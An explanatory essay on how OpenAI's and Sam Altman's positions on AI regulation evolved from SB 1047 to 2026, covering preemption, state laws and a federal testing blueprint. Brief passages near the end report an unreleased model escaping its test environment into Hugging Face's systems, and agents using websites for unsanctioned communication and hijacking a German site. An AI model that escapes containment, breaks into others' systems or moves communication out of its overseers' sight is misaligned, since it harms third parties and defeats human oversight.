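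Newsom was right that cost is a poor measure of danger, and the bill's fixed dollar figures would have kept the state from extending it to cheap models. But that is a reason to widen the bill, and acting on his complaint about basic functions would have narrowed it. Narrowing it by function would be difficult because, as Senator Hirono had noted at the 2023 hearing, a general-purpose model doesn't fit into one category of use.

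In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the governor's advice while the text could still be changed. He also warned that AI companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, because voluntary commitments were unenforceable and Congress was paralysed.

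Parts of SB 1047 reappeared in later laws. Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put the group's recommendations into law in 2025. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from his office, says SB 53's provisions include published safety protocols, reports of the most critical incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A requirement for outside audits came later, in 2026, when Illinois passed the first American law to include one, according to Wiener's office.

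### The rules or the regulator?

SB 1047 contained several things that Altman had asked for, usually in a weaker form.

| Subject | Altman's 2015 essay | Altman's 2023 requests | SB 1047 | OpenAI's objection in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those past an undefined "checkpoint" | The most capable future models | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | None |
| Testing | Companies show regulators what their systems can do | Models pass set tests before release | Developers design and run their own tests before use or release | None to the tests |
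| Outside checks | Reviewers read parts of the code | Auditors judge the model against safety standards | Auditors judge whether the company followed the law | None |
| Control during development | Airgapped computers, and human approval of each self-improvement | Licence conditions, such as security | Security, a protocol and a means of shutdown before training | None to the measures |
| Permission to release | Not required | Required | Not required | Did not arise |
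| Who enforces | A new agency of the US government | A new federal agency | California's attorney general, with rules that a state board approves | States should not regulate frontier models |

OpenAI's stated objection to SB 1047 was almost entirely about who should regulate AI. OpenAI and Altman had been consistent on that question, and in a later letter to Governor Newsom about harmonizing AI rules, the company said it had always argued for consistent federal guidelines. The objection alone therefore doesn't show that either of them changed position.

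OpenAI may also have objected to the bill's content. Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation", but never explained which part would do so. If he meant the confusion of many different state laws, a federal law would solve the problem. If he meant the work of writing protocols, testing models and paying auditors, a federal law with the same duties would slow companies just as much, and the licence Altman had requested would probably slow them more.

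The federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in the letter do little to clarify which he meant. Kwon presented three bills as part of an effort in Congress to regulate frontier models. By his description, one would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would improve AI education. None of those purposes would require OpenAI to test a model, hire an auditor or report an accident.

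## Why did OpenAI ask for federal law to override state AI laws?

OpenAI said it wanted federal law to override state AI laws because complying with many different state rules would slow American developers down, and China was close enough behind to benefit. The company made the request on 13 March 2025, in a 15-page submission to the White House. When it opposed SB 1047 the previous August, it had said that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, but it had not said what federal law should require. The submission proposed no federal safety duties and left companies to choose whether to work with the government.

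### How preemption works

Under the supremacy clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, or it can prohibit stricter state rules. Suppose California requires the maker of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, to publish its safety tests, while a federal law requires the company to send them to the Commerce Department. The company can obey both laws, so a court would probably let California's rule stand unless Congress had made clear that it wanted only federal rules.

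A president alone can't override state AI laws. An executive order directs federal officials but doesn't repeal state law. A federal agency's regulations can override state law only if Congress has given the agency enough power. OpenAI asked the White House to support preemption, but acknowledged in a footnote that it "will require an act of Congress".

The lawyer Oliver Roberts supported the request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), but he expected the law to be hard to draft. If Congress defined AI too broadly, it could accidentally override state rules on ordinary software. Congress would also have to choose which state laws to override, and Roberts suggested only those on how companies train, test and deploy frontier models, leaving states to regulate uses of AI such as job interviews. He wrote that Congress could then set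 federal standards for frontier models or "simply prevent the states from doing so without any federal standards".

Most of the later dispute was about that parenthesis. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial precedent. It stopped states from regulating air fares even though the federal government was giving up its own control of them. The precedent is only partial because Congress wanted competition to set fares but still required federal regulators to certify that aircraft were safe.

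### The March 2025 submission

The White House was writing an AI Action Plan and had asked the public for suggestions. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, replied for the company. Preemption was the first of his five subjects, ahead of export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. The plan would have worked roughly like this:

1. An American AI company, large or small, decides whether to join a partnership with the federal government, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".
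2. The Commerce Department runs the partnership, perhaps through a remodelled US AI Safety Institute, so that companies deal with one office. Federal agencies can offer testing on their own secure premises.
3. The government gives companies classified intelligence about threats, protects the information they share and makes it easier for them to win government contracts.
4. Companies that join also get "liability protections", including preemption of state regulations "that focus on frontier model security (e.g., CA SB 1047)".

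Lehane told Bloomberg that part of the incentive in this bargain "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff". He expected state reviews to be much worse than federal ones.

SB 1047 was an odd example, because Governor Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier. Lehane presumably meant bills like it. He also offered companies relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states that year, a count that overstates the problem. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that some of the bills put no requirements on the private sector. Many bills also never become law, and few of these were about the security of frontier models.

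The two passages therefore differ in how many state laws they would override. Lehane's wording on SB 1047 would have left in place most state laws on deepfakes or hiring, which OpenAI had accepted in 2024, while his wording on the 781 bills could have covered those laws too. The narrower reading fits better with his description of the plan as "tightly-scoped", but a member of Congress who wanted to override all state AI laws could have quoted the broader passage.

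OpenAI did support some government controls. In the same submission, Lehane asked for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China and suggested coordinated global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei's chips. He also wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't". But developers could decline to join the scheme, so it is unclear who would have held them accountable.

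### What the public would gain and lose

Suppose Heron's home state has a law like SB 1047, Heron is large enough for it to apply, and Congress adopts OpenAI's plan.

| | If Heron's maker stays out | If Heron's maker joins |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | State law requires them | The company and federal officials agree on them |
| Published safety protocol | State law requires it | Nobody requires it |
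| Report of a serious safety incident | Due to the state within 72 hours | The company decides whether to send one |
| Classified advice on threats | None | Available |
| Enforcement | The state attorney general can sue | Lehane named no federal enforcer |

The public would benefit in some ways if the company joined. Federal specialists who know how nuclear weapons work can check whether Heron reveals anything important, while a state official may not have permission to read the relevant documents. A company might also disclose more problems to a partner than to a prosecutor. One set of federal tests would spare a small developer from hiring lawyers in several states.

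In return, companies would no longer owe the public the duties in the middle column. Lehane didn't say how much access a company would have to give to qualify for protection, or what would happen if federal testers found a danger and the company released the model anyway. He also didn't define "liability protections". If they shielded companies from ordinary lawsuits as well as state regulations, people harmed by a model might be unable to recover their losses. Lehane didn't explain how the protections would fit with the division of liability that Altman had proposed in 2023.

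The plan also depended on states having AI laws, because companies would join partly to escape the duties those laws imposed. If no state imposed any, or if Congress overrode them for every company, a company would have much less reason to let federal testers in.

Other organisations that wanted national rules asked for more than OpenAI did. Just Security, which compared the submissions, reported that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also supported preemption. It said the Business Roundtable wanted the federal law to protect consumers too. Anthropic wanted Congress to give the AI Safety Institute legal authority for its work testing models for national security risks. According to IAPP, IBM wanted any legislation to include transparency and documentation requirements, while the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted a law aimed at large models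 that could threaten national security.

The American Bankers Association warned that without standards, AI companies would scramble over one another like "crabs in a bucket". It recommended banking, which has specialised supervisors, as a model. Altman had also cited banking in 2023.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, eight weeks after the submission, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at its hearing "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wanted to loosen AI rules, chaired the hearing. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He wrote that AGI had to be safe to reach its potential, and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. He did not ask for any regulation. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers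 against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, contrasted this with Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he mentioned safety dozens of times.

In Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025), a Tech Policy Press transcript, Cruz asks Altman how harmful it would be to the AI race if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replies, "I think that would be disastrous."

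Cruz's question was loaded. The EU's AI Act doesn't require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Cruz also said California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the state's legislature passed it before the governor vetoed it. Altman himself had made a well-known proposal for prior approval in the Senate two years earlier.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval either, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't, and that some policy was good. But he said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He then said that people board an aeroplane without testing it themselves because they trust that it is safe. This is a strange example from someone who had just called prior approval disastrous,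 because a regulator has to certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

His other answers were milder:

- Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) gives Altman's answer as "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later told Cruz that he was nervous about setting standards too early, but didn't mind a government body adopting ones that the industry had worked out.
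- John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, asked about voluntary evaluations by independent experts. Altman said outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had helped it find many things to improve.
- Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked about a patchwork of state rules. Altman said it would be "quite bad", because he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. He thought a single federal framework would be fine if it was "light touch".
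- John Fetterman, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, asked about the singularity. Altman talked about AI tools that help to create the next generation of tools, and said people had to approach this with "humility and some caution".

That last exchange was about self-improving AI. Altman had suggested requiring human checks on it in 2015, but in 2025 he called the prospect tremendously exciting and didn't suggest a rule for it.

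Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) treated the "disastrous" remark as a change from Altman's earlier endorsement of licensing, and noted that a different party was now in power. His best defence is that Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general, and one can oppose that and still want to license a few extremely powerful models.

The defence would be stronger if Altman had made the distinction himself. In 2023 he had wanted licensing as AI approached AGI, which by his own account was now less than four years away. The committee heard that prediction before he rejected prior approval without qualification. Unless he was making an unstated exception for the most capable models, he had reversed his 2023 position, though not that of his 2015 essay, which did not propose licensing.

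### Was America's lead narrow enough to matter?

In 2015 Altman had answered the same worry about foreign competition by pointing to America's large head start. Lehane now wrote that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently released R1, a strong and freely available model. Altman told Cruz that America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time".

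The change in position is legitimate if the facts changed. An argument that relied on a big lead is weaker when the lead is small. Also, by 2025 Chinese laboratories were making models comparable to American ones, which was not a serious concern in early 2015.

DeepSeek was less alarming than Lehane made it sound, though. Lehane himself described R1's abilities as "at best on par with several US models", and when Cruz asked how big a deal DeepSeek was, Altman said "Not a huge deal". Altman expected the company to produce more good models, but he worried most that its app might replace American apps around the world.

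The race argument also depends on how long safety rules would delay American models, which neither man estimated. Lummis put the lead over China at about six months. A rule that delayed every American model by five months would use up most of that lead, while a week of tests would barely affect it. OpenAI already tested its models before release, so only the additional delay from a law would matter. The argument is more convincing against 50 inconsistent audits than against one requirement to test.

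Altman cited the EU as an example of delay, saying that OpenAI often launched products that were not available there because of the "long process before a model can go out". But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so they could not have delayed those launches. Other European laws, such as those on privacy, may have.

Lehane's one good point about China was that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, especially if the Chinese company offers its model as a free download. California could fine OpenAI and collect the money, but would struggle to do the same to a laboratory in Hangzhou. However, a federal safety law would have the same problem. This is a reason to back up domestic rules with trade controls, as OpenAI proposed, but it doesn't favour federal law over state law.

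OpenAI also used the race to argue for other policies it wanted. In the copyright section, Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies lost their right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over".

### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz ended the May hearing by asking the witnesses whether they would support a "10 year learning period" on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great. Within days House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the House passed the bill on 22 May.

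The House text would have barred states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that treated AI like other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The ban would have been far broader than the narrow reading of OpenAI's submission, because it would also have stopped states from enforcing many rules on hiring software and deepfakes. Companies would not have had to share anything with the government in return. Altman had welcomed a federal approach, but the moratorium didn't contain one. He hadn't seen the text when he answered Cruz, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as an endorsement of it.

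Cruz compared his idea to the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he described as lasting ten years. Congress actually passed it for three years at first and then kept extending it. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because blocking a state safety rule may leave people with no other protection, whereas a blocked state internet tax doesn't need a federal replacement.

In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing funds. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had collapsed. But the vote shows that Congress wasn't willing to suspend state laws for a decade without agreeing on something to replace them.

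### The letter to Newsom

With state laws still in force, OpenAI tried a different approach by writing to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to count commitments made elsewhere as compliance with the state's own rules.

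Under OpenAI's proposal, a frontier developer would satisfy the state by either making a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), or signing a framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. PYMNTS quoted Lehane's argument that the Code already had requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". OpenAI also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers from duplicate rules, since early-stage teams, unlike large firms, often couldn't absorb the cost.

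By August, OpenAI was recommending the EU's code as a substitute for Californian law. This was surprising because Lehane had complained in March that some state bills were modelled on the EU's regulation of AI, and Altman had told the Senate in May that Europe's slow approvals were "extremely painful to users". OpenAI probably wanted to avoid preparing a second set of documents if it had to follow the code anyway.

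The Code was a much better substitute than an agreement with CAISI, because it is tied to a law that carries fines. Californians would have to rely on officials in Brussels to enforce it, but at least some officials would be responsible for doing so. An agreement with CAISI is voluntary and can contain whatever the company and the agency agree on. OpenAI had signed one in August 2024, before the agency changed its name. If California had accepted that agreement, OpenAI would already have complied with the new law.

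nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique on the newsletter site Substack, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI was shopping for the easiest regulator. That is a fair description of the CAISI option but not of the European one, where OpenAI had chosen a fairly demanding regulator. California could have avoided the loophole by accepting only commitments that matched its own duties and that somebody could enforce.

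Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). OpenAI got only a little of what it had asked for. Companies can meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard if a state office finds that standard at least roughly as strict, but signing the EU Code doesn't excuse them from the rest of the law.

Goryachev (2026), writing on a personal website, says OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. But OpenAI's letter asked for an easier way to comply, which would have weakened the bill but not blocked it. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards harmonizing state and federal rules.

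OpenAI was even more supportive of New York's RAISE Act, another frontier safety law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The "patchwork" of state laws on frontier safety then consisted of two fairly similar laws. OpenAI expressed support for the act while repeating its call for a federal law.

### The executive order and the political fund

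On 11 December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told officials to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules, except those on certain subjects, such as child safety.

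Because the order was not an act of Congress, it left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place. The task force could ask judges to strike them down, but it would need a legal ground, such as a claim that a state was unconstitutionally regulating commerce in other states. The threat of losing broadband money might still discourage a state from passing a new law. By the end of May 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override state rules on frontier AI.

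Some people in the industry were also spending money on elections. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light national rules for AI. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

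OpenAI said the company itself was not a donor, and it publicly supported the law whose sponsor the fund was trying to defeat. The donation from Brockman, OpenAI's president, is therefore evidence of his own views, and the fund's opposition to the sponsor can't be counted as a change in OpenAI's policy or in Altman's. This distinction may not reassure a legislator considering a similar bill, because Brockman's money could still be used against them in the next election, even if OpenAI praised the bill after it passed.

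### One national standard, or none yet?

The best case for a national standard begins with the fact that a company usually trains one frontier model and offers it everywhere. A California rule about training therefore affects users in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Roberts worried that California, home to most of the leading developers, could in effect set policy for the whole country. Conflicting rules also cost developers more than strict ones. If one state counts a model as dangerous because of its computing cost and another because of its test results, a developer has to prepare two sets of evidence about the same risk. The federal government also knows more than the states about weapons and foreign spies, and can negotiate with other countries.

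All of this supports a national standard with real requirements, but not removing state rules while Congress decides what those requirements should be. Opponents of early preemption can point to data privacy, where Congress has been debating a national law for years. At the May hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that because the United States never passed one, most American companies of any size now follow Europe's privacy law across their American operations. Blocking state AI laws could likewise leave Europe setting the rules that American AI companies follow.

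Early preemption would also weaken the pressure on Congress to pass a federal law. As long as companies face several state laws, they have a reason to lobby for a federal one and to accept real duties in return. If Congress gave them preemption first, they could oppose every later bill and lose nothing. States can test rules that Congress can then copy or avoid. After a year of reports under SB 53, for example, Congress would know much more about which incidents companies report and how much work reporting takes.

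Supporters of early preemption can reply that state experiments are expensive for the companies involved, and that a bad rule in California could do damage before Congress corrected it. Those concerns are a good reason for Congress to override a bad rule quickly, but not to suspend all state AI rules for ten years. Altman had told the Senate to expect AGI by January 2029, but the moratorium would have lasted until 2035.

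## What binding rules has OpenAI asked for since June 2026?

OpenAI has asked Congress to require government tests of the most capable AI models before release, yearly independent audits of the companies that build them, reports of serious safety incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. It has not asked Congress to let any official stop a release. It still wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

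These requests first appeared together in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint dated 2 June and announced the next day. In March 2025 OpenAI had proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. The blueprint would instead require the most advanced developers to deal with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The evaluation before release

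OpenAI wanted Congress to build the system in stages. CAISI would first become a permanent institution with its own funding, freedom to hire quickly at competitive salaries, and access to classified computers. Evaluations would become compulsory only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI did not propose a date or say who would decide when it was ready.

Suppose CAISI is ready, the law applies to the imaginary model Heron, and Congress has allowed 60 days for each evaluation. (OpenAI wanted a deadline but did not suggest its length.) Heron's maker first tests for itself whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether people might lose control of it, and how far it has moved towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company then adds safeguards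 and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

On 1 March the company gives CAISI access to Heron. CAISI's staff have until 30 April to test what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk is left.

| CAISI's position on 30 April | Can the company release Heron? | What must it publish about the evaluation? | Can federal agencies use Heron? |
|---|---|---|---|
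| It has finished and found nothing serious | Yes | The findings | Yes |
| It has finished, found a serious danger and recommended fixes | Yes, with or without the fixes | The findings and its response to them | Apparently yes, because the blueprint requires an evaluation but not a pass |
| It has not finished | Yes, without penalty | Nothing yet | No, unless Heron has had another recognized evaluation |

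The company can release Heron in all three cases. OpenAI explicitly said that CAISI should recommend safeguards and "not … approve or block deployments". *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, on thezvi's newsletter, complains that it is unclear what should happen if tests suggest a model is too dangerous to release.

The blueprint offers a partial answer. It would require companies to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, with "enforceable consequences" for neglecting their safety obligations. If Heron's maker ignored a warning and the model then helped someone shut down a power grid, a court would have CAISI's findings. That prospect would frighten most companies, but OpenAI said the framework's main purpose was to reduce the most severe risks, and a penalty after a catastrophe is a poor way to do that. SB 1047 would at least have let a court issue an injunction before anyone was hurt,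 though it left the tests to developers, while the blueprint brings in government specialists.

The deadline is reasonable because without one, an understaffed agency could leave a model waiting for a year. But OpenAI's version excuses the developer whenever CAISI lacks staff, hardware or time, so a Congress that disliked the law could disable it by cutting CAISI's budget. Congress could fix this by allowing one extension, or by pausing the deadline while the company is slow to answer questions. The ban on federal use of unevaluated models would also give some companies a reason to wait for an evaluation.

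OpenAI argued that a strong system needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". Altman had asked the Senate for such a gatekeeper in 2023. Several sources of expertise are better than one for testing a model, but that doesn't explain why nobody should be able to act on a bad result.

### Audits, incidents and whistleblowers

Large frontier developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed the federal rules and their own published safety frameworks. Separately, organizations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments of developers above a capability threshold. They would look at progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models in use inside the company, security, and internal monitoring, and send their findings to CAISI.

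The technical assessments matter more than the audits, because a company can follow a poor safety plan exactly. The audits also have the usual weakness that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be rehired.

OpenAI's June proposal would have required companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including dangerous behaviour by a model and unauthorized access to its weights. Unless "deployed" covers internal tests, this wording would not have required a report in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model left its testing environment and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI tried to close a similar gap in state law in late August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation too, according to Goryachev. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unusual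 for a company to ask for more rules.

OpenAI has asked for rules that would protect employees from retaliation if they take "credible concerns" about severe risks, safety failures or lawbreaking to company leaders, regulators or other appropriate authorities. The protection presumably would not cover employees who go to newspapers. Employees would also have to guess which concerns a court would later consider credible.

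The blueprint is tougher than the 2025 plan on liability. OpenAI had then offered "liability protections" to companies that joined its partnership, whereas it now said the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors". (That still leaves room for partial ones.)

In exchange, Congress would override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still make rules on subjects such as child protection, electricity and AI education. The override would be much narrower than the relief from 781 state bills that OpenAI asked for in 2025.

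### What the blueprint leaves for others to build

Most commentators asked why OpenAI had written the blueprint, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed each provision and asked what would make the blueprint work.

The Institute's first complaint was that if Congress began by overriding state law, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones could work. The compulsory evaluations, comparable safety reports and audits all depend on test methods, measurements and certified assessors that don't exist yet and will take years to build, while overriding state law takes one vote.

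The most serious problem with the blueprint is that state rules could end before federal testing is ready. OpenAI wrote that Congress should override the states "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but Congress could enact a framework long before anyone has hired the testers. Suppose Congress passed the whole plan in January 2027 and CAISI needed two years to get ready. Heron's maker could release the model in 2028 without a federal evaluation, and California could no longer enforce its own frontier-safety rules. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

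The Institute also objected that OpenAI hadn't defined its terms, including "severe risk", on which the duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depend. "Critical safety incident" could be just as troublesome. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. But a blueprint doesn't need the precision of a statute, and Congress could start from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The lack of agreed tests for recursive self-improvement and loss of control is a harder problem. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the companies it will be testing.

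The Institute's third concern was that the proposal would bind companies too weakly. The evaluation would bind them only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases, and liability, which would help enforce the other duties, appears as a single principle. The Institute also questioned whether the country needed a new industry of private assessors to examine roughly five companies, when a government team might be quicker and more independent.

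Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute called this "a sharply different answer". Anthropic's plan is much closer than OpenAI's to what Altman had asked for in 2023.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its route to a national law "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026) explained how it should work in a 15 July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass laws that mirror one another, so that companies face what amounts to a national standard before Congress acts. Congress would then turn the standard into federal law, and the United States would use that law as the basis for an international one.

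In Lehane's account, the first step was well under way. California had set out the disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added independent verification. He wanted other states to keep to three requirements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He saw a danger of "policy creep" if states went beyond these. He also wanted states to leave managing major national security risks and carrying out highly technical reviews to federal experts.

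Lehane described the states as laboratories of democracy, but only in areas beyond frontier safety. On frontier safety, he wanted them to adopt the same rules. That isn't unreasonable if the rules are good, and it would spare developers conflicting duties. But it gives a state no room to find out whether a stronger rule, such as a power to stop a release, would work better.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed to Florida, where the attorney general had proposed criminal sanctions and a power to suspend AI companies from operating in the state. OpenAI did not praise any experiment of that kind. In the outlet's view, OpenAI cared about which rules states made, not whether they made any. That seems right, and OpenAI more or less said so in July. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, emphasized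 the venue instead. The venue clearly matters to OpenAI too, but it has also backed several state laws because it likes their content.

Altman proposed the international part of the plan in the *Financial Times*, after a G7 meeting that the heads of leading AI companies attended. His proposal, which Lehane quoted, was for a US-led international forum that would establish accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

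The forum would rely mainly on access to American models, unlike the international inspectorate that Altman and his co-founders proposed in 2023. Countries that wanted the best American models would have to accept the rules. This approach might work well for Kenya or Brazil, but it would do little to restrain a country that could build its own models. It would also lose most of its influence if China offered models nearly as good with no conditions.

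### The September statement

OpenAI appealed to Congress again on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", meaning rules that depend on what a model can do, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Congress was due to adjourn in December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

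Much of the statement repeated proposals in the June blueprint for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. Lehane wanted these duties to apply to a few well-resourced laboratories and to exempt start-ups and most openly released models. He also made two requests that went further than the blueprint.

OpenAI asked for a rule requiring developers to monitor models for misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that go against its makers' intentions or limits, and to show that they have effective safeguards against it. It asked for a second rule requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any other organization whose systems a model breaks into during development or evaluation. The June wording on incidents had largely missed this period before release.

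The duty to notify is still narrow. A company would have to give notice only if its model bypassed another organization's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten websites for unsanctioned communication and had also hijacked a German website, and that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it. Lehane's rule would probably require notice of the hijacking but not of messages left on a website that anyone can post to, although a regulator would surely want to know about those too. Lehane said OpenAI was still working out which other incidents the law should cover.

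Lehane mentioned an alignment evaluation that OpenAI had introduced for its own model Astra before wider use inside the company. The Next Web wrongly listed compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among the rules OpenAI wanted Congress to impose.

Lehane also wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. This may be the strongest demand in the statement, but he did not say what would cross a bar or who could order a company to stop. He promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when it could not make a system safe enough, as its own policy required, and said it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until that was safe. In both cases, OpenAI would decide what was safe.

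Altman himself spoke about pace a few days later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay on 12 September calling on companies to pace the development of frontier AI. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This was a voluntary promise, not a request for a law. In 2023, he and his co-founders had gone further, raising the possibility of an enforced yearly limit on AI progress. Semafor's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) observed that the sudden agreement among chief executives was not matched among legislators.

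### The four California bills

Lehane said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted, and endorsed four Californian bills:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organizations that are qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register, and sets rules on their independence and openness.
- SB 1119 deals with children and teenagers who use companion chatbots. It requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls.
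- AB 1864 requires companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of desktop machines that do the same, to follow federal screening standards. It aims to stop people from using AI to help create a dangerous virus and then ordering the parts.

OpenAI admitted that it had not endorsed some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, an agency report, said the company had also lobbied against some of them. Neither Lehane nor the agency named the bills. SB 813 is a plausible candidate, because in July Lehane wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, and in September he still wrote that he would prefer a federal system of assessment. But this is a guess, and even if OpenAI declined to endorse SB 813, it may not have lobbied against it.

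OpenAI endorsed all four bills after they had passed the legislature, so it could influence only Governor Newsom's decision to sign them. Reuters reports that he signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the day OpenAI endorsed them, while The Next Web dates the signing a day earlier. The endorsements are therefore better evidence of which rules OpenAI is willing to accept than of which it has helped to pass.

### Was it a U-turn?

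Compared with OpenAI's earlier proposals, its September statement looks less like a reversal than much of the press suggested. Euronews ran the headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), and NDTV's report called the statement a reversal by a company that had resisted regulation.

| Subject | March 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Voluntary | Compulsory, once CAISI is ready | Compulsory |
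| Independent checks | No duty proposed | Yearly audits and periodic technical assessments | The same, with support for California's rules on assessors and auditors |
| Incident reports | No duty proposed | For deployed models | Also notice to victims of break-ins during development |
| Monitoring of models during development | No duty proposed | Outside assessors look at the company's monitoring | Developers must monitor for misalignment |
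| State laws on frontier safety | Override them for companies that join the partnership | Override them once a federal framework is in place | Support them until Congress acts |
| Official power to stop a release | None | Expressly none | None named |

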